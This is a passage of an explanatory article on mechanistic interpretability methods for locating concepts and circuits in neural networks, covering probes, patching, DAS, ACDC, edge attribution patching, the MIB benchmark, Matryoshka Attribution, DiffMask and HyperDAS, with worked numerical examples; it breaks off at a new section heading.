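# Training a second model to find where a neural network represents a concept

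## What it means to locate a concept in a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its intermediate numbers may represent things a person would recognise, such as which country a city is in. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies those numbers and the steps that produce them. Much of this research consists of picking a concept or task and searching for the part of the network responsible for it. Researchers usually have to start over for each new concept. Several groups have tried to avoid this by training a second neural network, which takes the internal state of the first as input and predicts where the concept is represented. The network under study is called the target model, and its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed throughout the search.

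*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines a concept as any unit of information that recurs across contexts and stays recognisably the same, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". This definition allows for concepts that no human has a word for, but most searches are for concepts that people can name, because somebody has to say what to look for.

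### Layers, tokens and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Meta's Llama 3 models split "Vienna" into pieces, the last of which is "nna". The transformer then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in that model). A network's activations at one of its parts are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. Unlike the network's weights, activations change with every input.

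Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, which is how the position of "in", at the end of "Vienna is in", can come to carry something about Vienna. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that the vector h after layer ℓ is

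h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Every component reads from it and adds to it, but the stream itself does no computing. Whatever a component adds stays available to later layers unless another component cancels it, so a search can easily find the same information at several consecutive layers.

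The individual numbers in the residual stream mean little by themselves, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons inside an MLP are better defined, but they too can mix concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It proposes using directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, as the basic unit instead. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. If a concept needs several directions, they span a subspace, which a researcher can alter without changing the rest of the vector. It is uncertain how far this picture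 holds. Barez and colleagues find support for the claim that some concepts lie along directions, but substantial evidence that not all of them do.

### A position, a subspace or a circuit

The statement that a model "stores" a city's country somewhere can mean at least three things. It may refer to a position, which is one layer and one token, such as the last token of the city's name a third of the way through the layers. The whole vector at that position holds much more than the country. A narrower claim is that the country is stored in a particular subspace at that position, separate from the language, the continent and the time zone.

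Locating a concept can also mean finding a circuit, a small part of the network's computation graph that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and its edges carry one component's output to a later component's input. Finding the position or subspace that holds a value at one moment does not identify the circuit that computes and uses that value. For example, knowing the subspace for "country" does not show which attention heads wrote to it.

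### Why finding the information is not enough

The simplest way to look for a concept is with a probe, a small classifier that is often linear. To look for a city's country, for example, a researcher runs many city names through the target model, records the vector at one position for each, labels it with the correct country, and trains the probe to predict the label. High accuracy on new examples shows that the vector contains information about the country.

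A probe that can read a concept from a model's activations does not show that the model uses the concept. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress that probes detect correlation, and that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses. The problem gets worse with more powerful probes. If a vector identified only the word "Paris", a large enough classifier could learn for itself which country goes with which word.

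*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that, in vision transformers that count objects, the tokens that affect the answer are not always the ones from which a probe can read the count. In the last layer, a probe reads the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but overwriting those tokens no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting the object tokens flips the answer, although probes recover little about the count from them.

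In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside a single probe. The probe reads truthfulness from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model labels factual statements True or False under an instruction to deceive. They split the activations into thousands of separate features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligns with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The top 16 features in the two rankings had only two in common. Removing features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference between 27% and 6% overstates the effect somewhat, since it shrank to about 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on half of the data and tested on the other half.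 The order stayed the same, but the size of the gap is less certain, and the result comes from one probe on one model.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

To learn whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. The crudest way is to set it to zero, and another is to set it to its average over a dataset. A third method, called an interchange intervention or patching, replaces part of the activation on one input with its value on another input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer patching on the grounds that zeros and averages push the network into states that real inputs would not produce.

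*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to choose where to make the swap. In its example, the base prompt is "Vienna is in", which the target model should complete with "Austria". The counterfactual prompt is "I love Paris", which does not mention a country.

1. Run the target model on "I love Paris" and save the vector at "Paris" at some chosen layer.
2. Run it on "Vienna is in" up to the same layer, and overwrite part of the vector at "nna" with the matching part of the saved one.
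3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the next word.

If the model now outputs "France", the swapped part carries the country and the later layers depend on it. If it still outputs "Austria", either the swapped part doesn't carry the country or the swap came too late. Attention heads may already have copied the country to the final token, from which the model predicts the next word.

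Swapping the whole vector would prove too little. The later layers would receive everything the model has computed about Paris at that point, and the prompt would in effect become "Paris is in". To test the country alone, the swap has to stay within a subspace:

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_cf − R h_base)

Here h_base is the vector at "nna", h_cf is the saved vector at "Paris", and R is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Multiplying a vector by R gives its coordinates inside the subspace, and multiplying those coordinates by Rᵀ turns them back into a full vector. The formula therefore replaces the part of the Vienna vector that lies in the subspace with the same part of the Paris vector, and leaves the rest unchanged. Sun and colleagues use a subspace of 128 dimensions, out of the 4,096 in Llama 3's vectors.

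A second prompt checks that the subspace is narrow enough. Given "People in Vienna speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "German". If the answer changes to "French", the subspace also contains the language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this pair of checks, with 3,552 cities among its entities. Its Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as predicted, its Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, and its Disentangle score is the average of the two. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, reports that swapping the full vector fails entirely on these tasks because it changes the other attributes too.

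Some of the benchmark's tests are odd because they require changing one attribute while preserving another that depends on it. A country determines its continent, yet replacing Paris's country with Tokyo's must change the country to Japan and leave the continent as Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not represent two attributes separately, in which case no subspace could score perfectly on both checks. A middling score can therefore be due to the target model as much as to the search.

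### Testing a circuit

To test a circuit, the experimenter does the opposite, keeping the candidate part and replacing everything else. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) illustrates this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research relies. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the model should continue with "John". A corrupted version of the prompt changes one of the names so that the answer changes too. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt but overwrites every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, so any remaining ability to answer correctly comes from the circuit.

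Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output then matches that of the whole network. Khadka measures it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut

KL is the divergence between the full model's next-token predictions and the circuit's. KL_cut is the divergence when the circuit is empty and the experimenter has overwritten every edge. Faithfulness, f, is 1 when the circuit's predictions match the full model's perfectly and 0 when the circuit does no better than an empty one. If overwriting every edge gives a divergence of 4 and a candidate circuit gives 0.2, the candidate's faithfulness is 0.95.

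The whole network trivially scores 1, so the score means little unless the circuit's size is reported with it. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match the model well on average over a dataset but badly on single prompts, and that the score depends on exactly how the experimenter does the replacement.

### How many places there are to search

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which together with the input and output make 158 nodes. Each component writes to a stream that all later components read, so roughly 32,000 edges connect the nodes, counting each attention head's query, key and value inputs separately. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit as a yes-or-no choice for every edge. GPT-2 small therefore has 2 to the power of 32,000 possible circuits, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

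Useful circuits are tiny by comparison. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 edges for the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Tan and colleagues show that the effect of altering one edge can depend on another edge that feeds the same component, so judging each edge on its own won't reliably find those 68.

An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, given a 20-token prompt, has 32 × 20 = 640 combinations of layer and token to consider. A swap also needs a source. If the counterfactual prompt has 20 tokens too, and any of them may supply the new value within the same layer, there are 12,800 pairs. The researcher must also find a subspace at each position under consideration. Subspaces vary continuously, so they can't be tried one by one and have to be trained, as in distributed alignment search. Researchers often narrow the search by assuming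 that information about an entity is at the last token of its name, though Sun and colleagues note that this does not hold for all entities.

### Searching each time or training once

A per-case search starts from scratch for each concept or task. An amortised search uses most of its compute once, to train a model that researchers then apply to many concepts or tasks. Khadka criticises existing circuit methods as "automated, but not amortised". If a per-case search takes compute c, training the second model takes T and each later use of it takes s, then the amortised search uses less compute in total after more than T/(c − s) concepts, provided that s is smaller than c. Amortisation can fail because there are too few concepts to make up for the compute used in training, or because the trained model does badly on concepts outside its training, which then need a fresh search.

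Researchers take roughly three approaches to the size of the search. Some still run a new search each time but reduce the computation it takes, for instance by estimating the effect of all edges from a handful of passes through the network instead of testing them one at a time. Others train a locator, which may predict a subspace from a description of the concept or a circuit from the computation graph. To predict circuits, Tan and colleagues train on ground-truth circuits, which are known to be correct because the networks were constructed to contain them. A third group seeks a description in words instead of a location. They use activation explainers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations or to answer questions about them.

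The disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether a trained searcher saves any work on networks with billions of parameters, given that Khadka worked on GPT-2 small and Tan and colleagues on small semi-synthetic transformers. The second is whether the searcher finds representations that the target model already had. Sun and colleagues raise this concern about their own system, because a second model with enough freedom might find a change to the vector at "nna" that makes the target model output "France" even though the country was never represented there. The third is whether a concept has only one location. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Changing a single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request, but unidentified structures elsewhere in the network may do the same job.

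## The case for searching anew for each concept

To search for one concept, a researcher needs only the target model, some prompts and a way to score the output. The search doesn't require solved cases, such as the ground-truth circuits on which Tan and colleagues train, so no other concept has to be located first. A per-case search also has no training set, so it can't fail to generalize to concepts outside one.

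Searching anew for each concept takes much less compute than it used to, which weakens the usual objection to it. For one pair of prompts, the first automated method needed about 32,000 passes through GPT-2 small, while the most efficient current method needs three. The less compute each search takes, the more concepts a trained searcher has to handle before it saves as much compute as its training used.

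### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates a routine that researchers had been carrying out by hand. It begins with the whole computation graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take a node, starting with the output, and pick one of its incoming edges.
2. Overwrite that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
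3. If the rise is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node towards the input.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.05. ACDC deletes an edge if removing it raises the divergence to 0.053, but keeps it if removing it raises the divergence to 0.09. ACDC tests each edge on the graph left by earlier deletions, and the edges that survive are the circuit. On the year-completion task, 68 edges survived, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

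Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that ACDC needs one forward pass per candidate edge. That is manageable for GPT-2 small, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million edges, counted the same way. ACDC's results also depend on choices that have little to do with the target model, and Conmy and colleagues describe it as "not robust". In one of their experiments, the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it overwrote edges with zeros but did badly when it overwrote them with corrupted values.

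### Estimating every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of a swap without carrying it out. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is u's output on the original prompt, and x′_u is its output on the counterfactual one. L measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "John" to "Mary". The gradient ∂L/∂x_v is the rate at which L changes as v's input changes. Multiplying that rate by the size of the change gives the effect the swap would have if L changed linearly with v's input. One backward pass gives the gradients at all components, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, however many there are.

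L is not a straight line, and the estimate can be badly wrong where it flattens out. Suppose an attention head puts 99.9% of its attention on one name. A small change to the head's input barely moves that figure, so the gradient is close to zero, although a full swap would send the attention to the other name. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over m points between the counterfactual and the original run:

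s_IG(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σᵢ ∂L/∂x_v, with x_v at x′_v + (i/m)(x_v − x′_v) for i = 1, …, m

The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining which inputs a network's output depends on. With five points, EAP-IG takes about five times as many backward passes as EAP, which is still very little computation. Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default in their software library.

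Both scores are only a rough guide to the true circuit. *MIB* includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the John-and-Mary task (indirect object identification). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition built on MIB, reports that on this model EAP ranks a true edge above a false one 73% of the time, and EAP-IG does so 71% of the time. A version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations instead of the input reaches 81%, and a random ranking got 44%. An edge's EAP-IG score can also be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. One team in the competition recomputed the scores on many resamples of the data, discarded edges whose sign kept changing, and got circuits that behaved more like the whole model.

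A researcher also has to supply the pairs of prompts. This is easy for indirect object identification, where one can swap a name, but it takes work for an ordinary dataset of questions and answers. Seth and colleagues think this difficulty is the main reason circuit research has stayed with a handful of standard tasks. Their library can generate the second prompt from a template, and two of its better-tested algorithms don't need one. The number of examples can be small, as in MIB's training set for multiple-choice questions, which has 110.

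### Learning a subspace

ACDC and EAP find components and edges. To find the subspace that holds a value such as a city's country, the standard per-case method is distributed alignment search (DAS), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It makes the swap described in the previous section, which turns h_base into h_new by replacing only the part inside the subspace, and learns the matrix R from data. One can think of this as rotating the activation vector into new coordinates so that the first few hold the concept, with R consisting of the first few rows of the rotation. Gradient descent adjusts R to minimise

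Loss(R) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | promptᵢ, with h_new in place of h_base)

where yᵢ is the answer the model should give after the swap. For "Vienna is in" with a value from "Paris", yᵢ is "France". Researchers can add pairs such as "People in Vienna speak", for which yᵢ remains "German", so that the loss also penalises a subspace that carries the language. For a 128-dimensional subspace in Llama 3, R has about half a million trained numbers, against 8 billion weights in the model.

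Each R applies only to the vector at a particular layer and token. Gradient descent can turn the subspace gradually, but it can't move R from layer 10 to layer 11, because layers and tokens are discrete and the loss has no gradient between them. The researcher therefore trains a separate R at each candidate position and keeps the best. Searching all 640 positions counted earlier for a 20-token prompt would take 640 training runs, or 32 if the last token of the city's name is the only candidate token. An entry for this part of MIB has to specify both a position and a way of splitting up the vector there.

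Among the methods *MIB* compared for this purpose, DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to split activations into many features, did no better than single coordinates of the vector. In the later competition, one team improved on the benchmark's results with nonlinear projections, which go beyond a plain rotation. Critics doubt whether the network was using the subspace that DAS finds before the swap, and the same doubt applies to trained searchers.

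### How the benchmark scores a circuit

MIB's other part compares methods for finding circuits. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. A model is paired with a task only if it answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, which leaves 12 pairs if addition and subtraction count as separate tasks. Final scores come from a test set that entrants can't see.

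Faithfulness here rests on the logit difference m. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, and m is the logit of the original answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. For a circuit C, the whole network N and the empty circuit ∅,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the whole network has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −4 and a candidate circuit 2, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

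Measuring f at a single circuit size would favour some methods over others, so the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. An ordering of edges that kept f at 1 for every size would score about 1 on CPR and 0 on CMD. Adding edges in random order gives a CPR of about 0.25, because f stays near zero until half the network has been added and then climbs to 1.

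CPR can exceed 1 because some components push the model towards the wrong answer. A circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference between the right and wrong answers than the whole network has. In the example above, a circuit with a logit difference of 12 would have an f of 2.

The extra passes that EAP-IG takes sometimes raise the CPR considerably. For indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 0.26 for EAP, which is no better than chance, and 1.63 for EAP-IG. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the two methods score almost the same, at 1.00 and 1.05. Mondorf and colleagues' entry in the competition averaged three kinds of gradient score with the scores from a slower method, which was initialized with EAP-IG's results. This raised the CPR for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification from 1.85 to 2.43.

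### Matryoshka Attribution

A gradient method scores each edge separately, although the parts of a circuit work together. Mask learning addresses this by giving each component a weight between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept) and training all the weights together. Gradient descent adjusts them to preserve the model's answer, with a penalty on the number of components kept. A stronger penalty produces a smaller circuit, so researchers have to tune the penalty and train a separate mask for each circuit size they want.

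Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, drop the penalty and use a budget that changes at random during training. Every component H has a score s_H, which starts at zero. Each training step of their method, MAttr, runs as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components.
2. Turn the scores into weights α_H = σ(s_H + c_k), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A numerical search finds the constant c_k for which the weights add up to k.
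3. Run the target model on the original prompt, but replace each component's output with a mixture: α_H times the output it computes in this run, plus (1 − α_H) times its output on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Compute a loss, by default the negative logit difference, and adjust the scores to reduce it.

The function in step 2 is a sigmoid top-k mask, a smooth version of "keep the k highest-scoring components". A hard cut-off would have no useful gradient. Since c_k is the same for all components, a larger budget raises every weight without changing their order. The circuits are therefore nested like Russian dolls, hence the name, with the ten-component circuit contained in the twenty-component one. After training, the researcher sorts the components by score and cuts the list at any point, so one run gives circuits of every size.

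Nesting assumes that the target model's best small circuit is part of its best large one, which need not be true. The assumption seems mild, though. When Arora and colleagues trained ordinary masks separately at different sizes, with nothing forcing them to nest, the larger circuit contained on average 97% of the smaller one's components with one mask method and 90% with another.

### One step on four components

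In an example with four components, A to D, all scores are zero and the first budget drawn is k = 2. The weights must add up to 2 and the scores are equal, so c_k is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The target model runs with each component halfway between its two values.

The backward pass gives each component's effect g_H, the rate at which the loss changes as that component moves from its counterfactual value back to its own. A negative effect means that restoring the component helps. The gradient for its score is

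∂loss/∂s_H = σ′_H (g_H − ḡ)

where σ′_H = α_H(1 − α_H), here 0.25 for every component, and ḡ is the average effect, weighted by σ′. Say the effects are −2.0, −0.8, 0 and 0.4, so that ḡ is −0.6. The new score is minus the gradient times the learning rate, which is 3 in this example.

| Component | Effect g | Gradient | New score | Weight if next k = 1 | Weight if next k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
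| A | −2.0 | −0.35 | 1.05 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 | −0.45 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Component C had no effect on the loss, but its score still fell because restoring it helped less than restoring the average component. Only the order of the scores matters, so they rise and fall relative to each other and always add up to zero under plain gradient descent. In the next step, the mask is uneven. If k is 1, the run keeps nearly half of A and little of C and D, and the new effects measure how much each component helps when the others are kept in those proportions.

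The first step is also where MAttr meets the gradient methods. With all scores at zero, every weight equals t = k/N, so the target model runs at a point partway between the counterfactual run (t = 0) and the original run (t = 1), and σ′ is t(1 − t). The gradient at that point is the component's effect minus the average effect, times t(1 − t). Since k is random, the expected update averages this over the whole path:

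E[s_H] = −(η/6)(IG_H − average IG)

Here η is the learning rate, and IG_H is the integrated gradient of the loss for component H, which weights each point t on the path by 6t(1 − t) so that the middle counts most. One step of plain gradient descent thus reproduces integrated gradients, shifted so that the scores average zero, with an error that shrinks as 1/N. The proof covers only that step. After it, the mask favours some components, and the scores can reflect how components depend on one another.

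The experiments match the proof. On attention heads and MLPs, integrated gradients with ten points averages a CPR of 1.30 on MIB's validation data. MAttr scores 1.33 without the learning and 2.06 with it.

### The leaderboard result

Arora and colleagues report that the version of MAttr that scores edges ranks first on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. In their own tests, it beat EAP-IG on all 12 pairs of model and task. Training it took a modest amount of compute, with 5,000 steps of one backward pass each, while EAP-IG used 500 to 5,000 backward passes depending on the task.

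MAttr needed only 500 steps for whole components. Swapping each component separately and recording the true effect took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task, and the better of two versions of this procedure still scored 0.92 lower than MAttr on average. So even an exact measurement of what each component does alone is a poor way to choose a set of them. The simpler gradient methods scored lower still, and their rankings differed from MAttr's much more for MLPs than for attention heads.

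A CPR of 5.6 is strangely high for a measure of faithfulness, though. In the earlier example, with logit differences of 4 for the whole network and −4 for the empty circuit, an f of 5.6 would require a logit difference of about 41, so the circuit would exaggerate the model's behaviour about tenfold. On the benchmark's other metric, circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, whereas random circuits get about 0.7. The leaderboard result therefore shows that MAttr is very good at finding the parts that favour the right answer, but not that those parts together behave like the model.

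Arora and colleagues criticise the metric themselves. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high values at some circuit sizes can hide values below 1 at others. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, though researchers usually want a small one. Sizes from 50% to 100% of the network take up half of the horizontal axis, and sizes below 1% take up a hundredth. They propose a measure called compactness, which takes how often a circuit still scores the original answer above the counterfactual one, a figure that can't exceed 100%, and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale.

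The lead disappears by that measure. For edges, MAttr averages 0.83 on the validation data and EAP-IG about 0.93. Drawing small budgets more often during training brings MAttr roughly level and lowers CPR only slightly. For whole components the two kinds of method are nearly equal, at 0.48 for MAttr and 0.47 for integrated gradients. The exaggeration comes from the loss, and researchers can choose a different one. When Arora and colleagues trained on KL divergence from the full model's output instead, the average CPR over ten tasks fell from 1.67 to 0.98, close to the value for a faithful circuit, and compactness stayed at 0.52.

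This still supports per-case search, because a few thousand passes find small working circuits in an 8-billion-parameter model by either method. Searching for finer parts, such as single neurons, takes more care. On four arithmetic-like tasks, MAttr with its optimiser's default setting did no better than chance at ranking highly the neurons that earlier work had found important. With one constant changed, it matched or beat integrated gradients.

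### Reusing scores on another task

Arora and colleagues also used the ranking that MAttr learned on one task to build circuits for another, in Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking transferred well between some related tasks. Subtraction, addition and a task about months all gave high scores to the same two attention heads, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16, which agrees with earlier work on arithmetic. Rankings transferred better between tasks whose scores correlated more closely. The paper presents a selection of task pairs with strong transfer, so these results don't show how often a ranking would transfer to a task picked at random.

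When methods disagree, a per-case search can't show which is right. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, MAttr and the mask-learning methods give head 6 in layer 9 a high score, while integrated gradients and direct swaps score it among the lowest. All the methods give a low score to one head that the published analysis of the circuit includes as a backup. A researcher could settle such cases only with a network whose circuit is known in advance.

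MAttr's scores are also averages over a dataset, so they describe a task as a whole. To learn which components matter for one prompt, or for a later version of the same model, a researcher would have to train again. Arora and colleagues suggest an "attribution metamodel" as future work. This trained network would take the target model's representations, or features of the prompt, and directly output the attribution scores for that prompt, task or version.

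## The case for training a model to predict the location from a description

Finding where Llama 3 represents a city's country is similar to finding where it represents the city's language. Both searches cover the same layers and often use the same prompts, and both may well end at the last token of the city's name. Yet when the researcher moves from country to language, DAS starts again with an untrained matrix at every candidate position, using nothing learned in the first search. A second model trained on many concepts could learn what their locations have in common and use that to predict the location of a new concept from a short description.

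### Predicting instead of searching

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced an early version of this idea, called DiffMask. They wanted to know which words of an input a language model needs for its answer. One can search for the smallest set of words that preserves the output, a method known as erasure, but the number of possible sets doubles with each extra word. DiffMask trains a small network to predict the set:

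1. Run the target model on the input and save its hidden states (the activations at each token) up to some layer.
2. Feed these states to a small classifier, which marks each word as "keep" or "mask".
3. Replace the masked words with a learned filler vector and run the target model again.
4. Adjust the classifier so that it masks more words, as long as the output stays within a fixed distance of the original.

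After training on a whole dataset, the classifier needs only one pass to handle a new input. De Cao and colleagues write that "we predict rather than search". The masks also show how many layers the target model needs to determine that a word is irrelevant. In one example, a 24-layer BERT model (an older language model from Google) answers a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, using a passage that also names their hotel. The classifier can't rule out the hotel until it reads the states of layers 13 to 16.

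### Whether sharing prevents overfitting

De Cao and colleagues claim that amortising has a second benefit, unrelated to speed. In their toy task, a small network reads a list of digits and decides, for example, whether there are more 8s than 1s. It is right over 99% of the time, so it must be counting both. Yet an erasure search keeps a single 8 and deletes everything else, because a list with one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. They call this hindsight bias. The search has found a shorter input that produces the same output, which reveals little about how the network handled the full list. DiffMask, their amortised method, keeps all the 8s and all the 1s.

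*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) tested the claim directly by running a similar method with and without amortisation. The method was applied to a graph neural network, which passes messages along the edges of a graph. The network had to decide whether a graph contains more edges of one colour than of another, for example more black edges than blue ones. The correct explanation in that case is all the black and blue edges. Erasure found 17% of the correct edges. The non-amortised version, which optimises a separate mask for each graph, found 26%, and the amortised version found all of them with almost no false positives.

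In this task, the reason is that the amortised version applies one learned rule to every edge, and the rule's only input is what the target network has computed by that layer. One black edge looks much like another in that input, so the rule has no basis for keeping one and dropping the rest. The input also doesn't yet show which colour will win. A mask optimised for a single graph doesn't have to follow a shared rule or depend only on that input.

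Amortising therefore protects against overfitting here, but the comparison removes both restrictions at once, so we can't tell from it whether the shared rule or the limited view matters more. A method can also avoid overfitting without amortising. Integrated gradients, which involves no training, found 94% of the correct edges, though 12% of the edges it picked were wrong. Among per-case searches, those that optimise on a single example are the most prone to overfitting. DAS and MAttr are partly protected because they fit one subspace or ranking to a whole dataset.

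Schlichtkrull and colleagues found the same pattern in a real question-answering network with three layers. In the non-amortised masks, 91% of the kept edges were in the top layer and 0.4% were in the bottom layer, while in the amortised masks about half were in the bottom layer. Removing the whole bottom layer lowered the network's accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, which agrees with the amortised result.

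Both systems share work across the examples of one task. Neither takes a description of what to look for, so each new task requires training a new classifier.

### From a description to a swap

HyperDAS adds the description. Sun and colleagues built it as a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets parameters used in another network or in an intervention on it. Here the output determines an interchange intervention in Llama 3, namely which tokens to swap and in which subspace. The layer ℓ is fixed beforehand. For the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it works as follows:

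1. The description, "the country of a city", enters a transformer with eight blocks. Besides the usual components, each block has two cross-attention modules, which copy information from another network. One reads Llama 3's activations on the Vienna prompt and the other reads those on the Paris prompt, at all layers. The vector at the last token of the description, e, then combines the description with information about both runs.
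2. HyperDAS scores every pair of a Vienna-prompt token and a Paris-prompt token. It merges the two tokens' vectors at layer ℓ into one with a learned linear map, and compares the result with e. The scores form a matrix G with a row for each Vienna-prompt token, a column for each Paris-prompt token, and an extra column for leaving the token alone.
3. A small MLP turns e into another vector, v, which sets the subspace.
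4. HyperDAS makes the swap, and Llama 3 finishes its run.

To get a gradient for the choice of token, HyperDAS turns each row of G into weights that add up to 1 during training, and uses them to blend the vectors:

h_mix,b = G_b,keep h_b + Σ_c G_b,c h_c

Here h_b is the vector at token b of the Vienna prompt, and h_c is the vector at token c of the Paris prompt. If the weights for "nna" are 0.8 on "Paris" and 0.2 on staying unchanged, its mixture is 0.8 times the Paris vector plus 0.2 times its own. The swap is then the same as in DAS, with the mixture as the source.

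HyperDAS uses the same loss as DAS, and its training data include prompts about other attributes, whose answers should not change. Gradients flow back through Llama 3 into the hypernetwork. Training requires only the correct answers, so no one has to label the right token or subspace.

### Turning the subspace

HyperDAS doesn't construct a new subspace for each concept. It trains one matrix R′, of the same kind as the R in DAS, and reflects it in a way that depends on v:

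R = R′H, with H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

H is a Householder transformation, and I is the identity matrix. H reverses v and leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged. Because this reflection preserves lengths and angles, the rows of R remain perpendicular unit vectors for any v. The hypernetwork therefore has to output only the 4,096 numbers in v instead of a whole matrix with 128 rows.

In two dimensions, let v = (1, 1). Then vvᵀ is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones and vᵀv is 2, so

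H = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] − [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]]

This turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Suppose the base vector is (3, 5) and the counterfactual vector is (7, 2). Swapping with R′, whose single row is (1, 0), replaces the first coordinate and gives (7, 5). Swapping with R, whose row is (0, −1), replaces the second and gives (3, 2). The minus sign has no effect because R appears twice in the swap formula. With v = (2, 1), the row would become (−0.6, −0.8), which mixes both coordinates.

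In two dimensions, a reflection can turn a line into any other line through the origin, but it changes a large subspace much less. It leaves every direction in R′ that is perpendicular to v unchanged, so it replaces at most one of the 128 dimensions. The subspaces for any two concepts therefore share at least 126 dimensions.

Sun and colleagues looked at the vectors v that the trained hypernetwork produces for attributes of cities. The vectors are all quite similar, but those for the same attribute are closer together, and those for latitude and longitude are nearly the same. Huang and colleagues had already found that those two attributes were hard to separate in Llama 2. Sun and colleagues conclude, correctly, that HyperDAS places different attributes in different subspaces, but the formula allows the subspaces to differ in at most two dimensions. Either those dimensions account for nearly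 all the difference between swapping the country and swapping the language, or the choice of tokens accounts for part of it.

### Blocking the shortcuts

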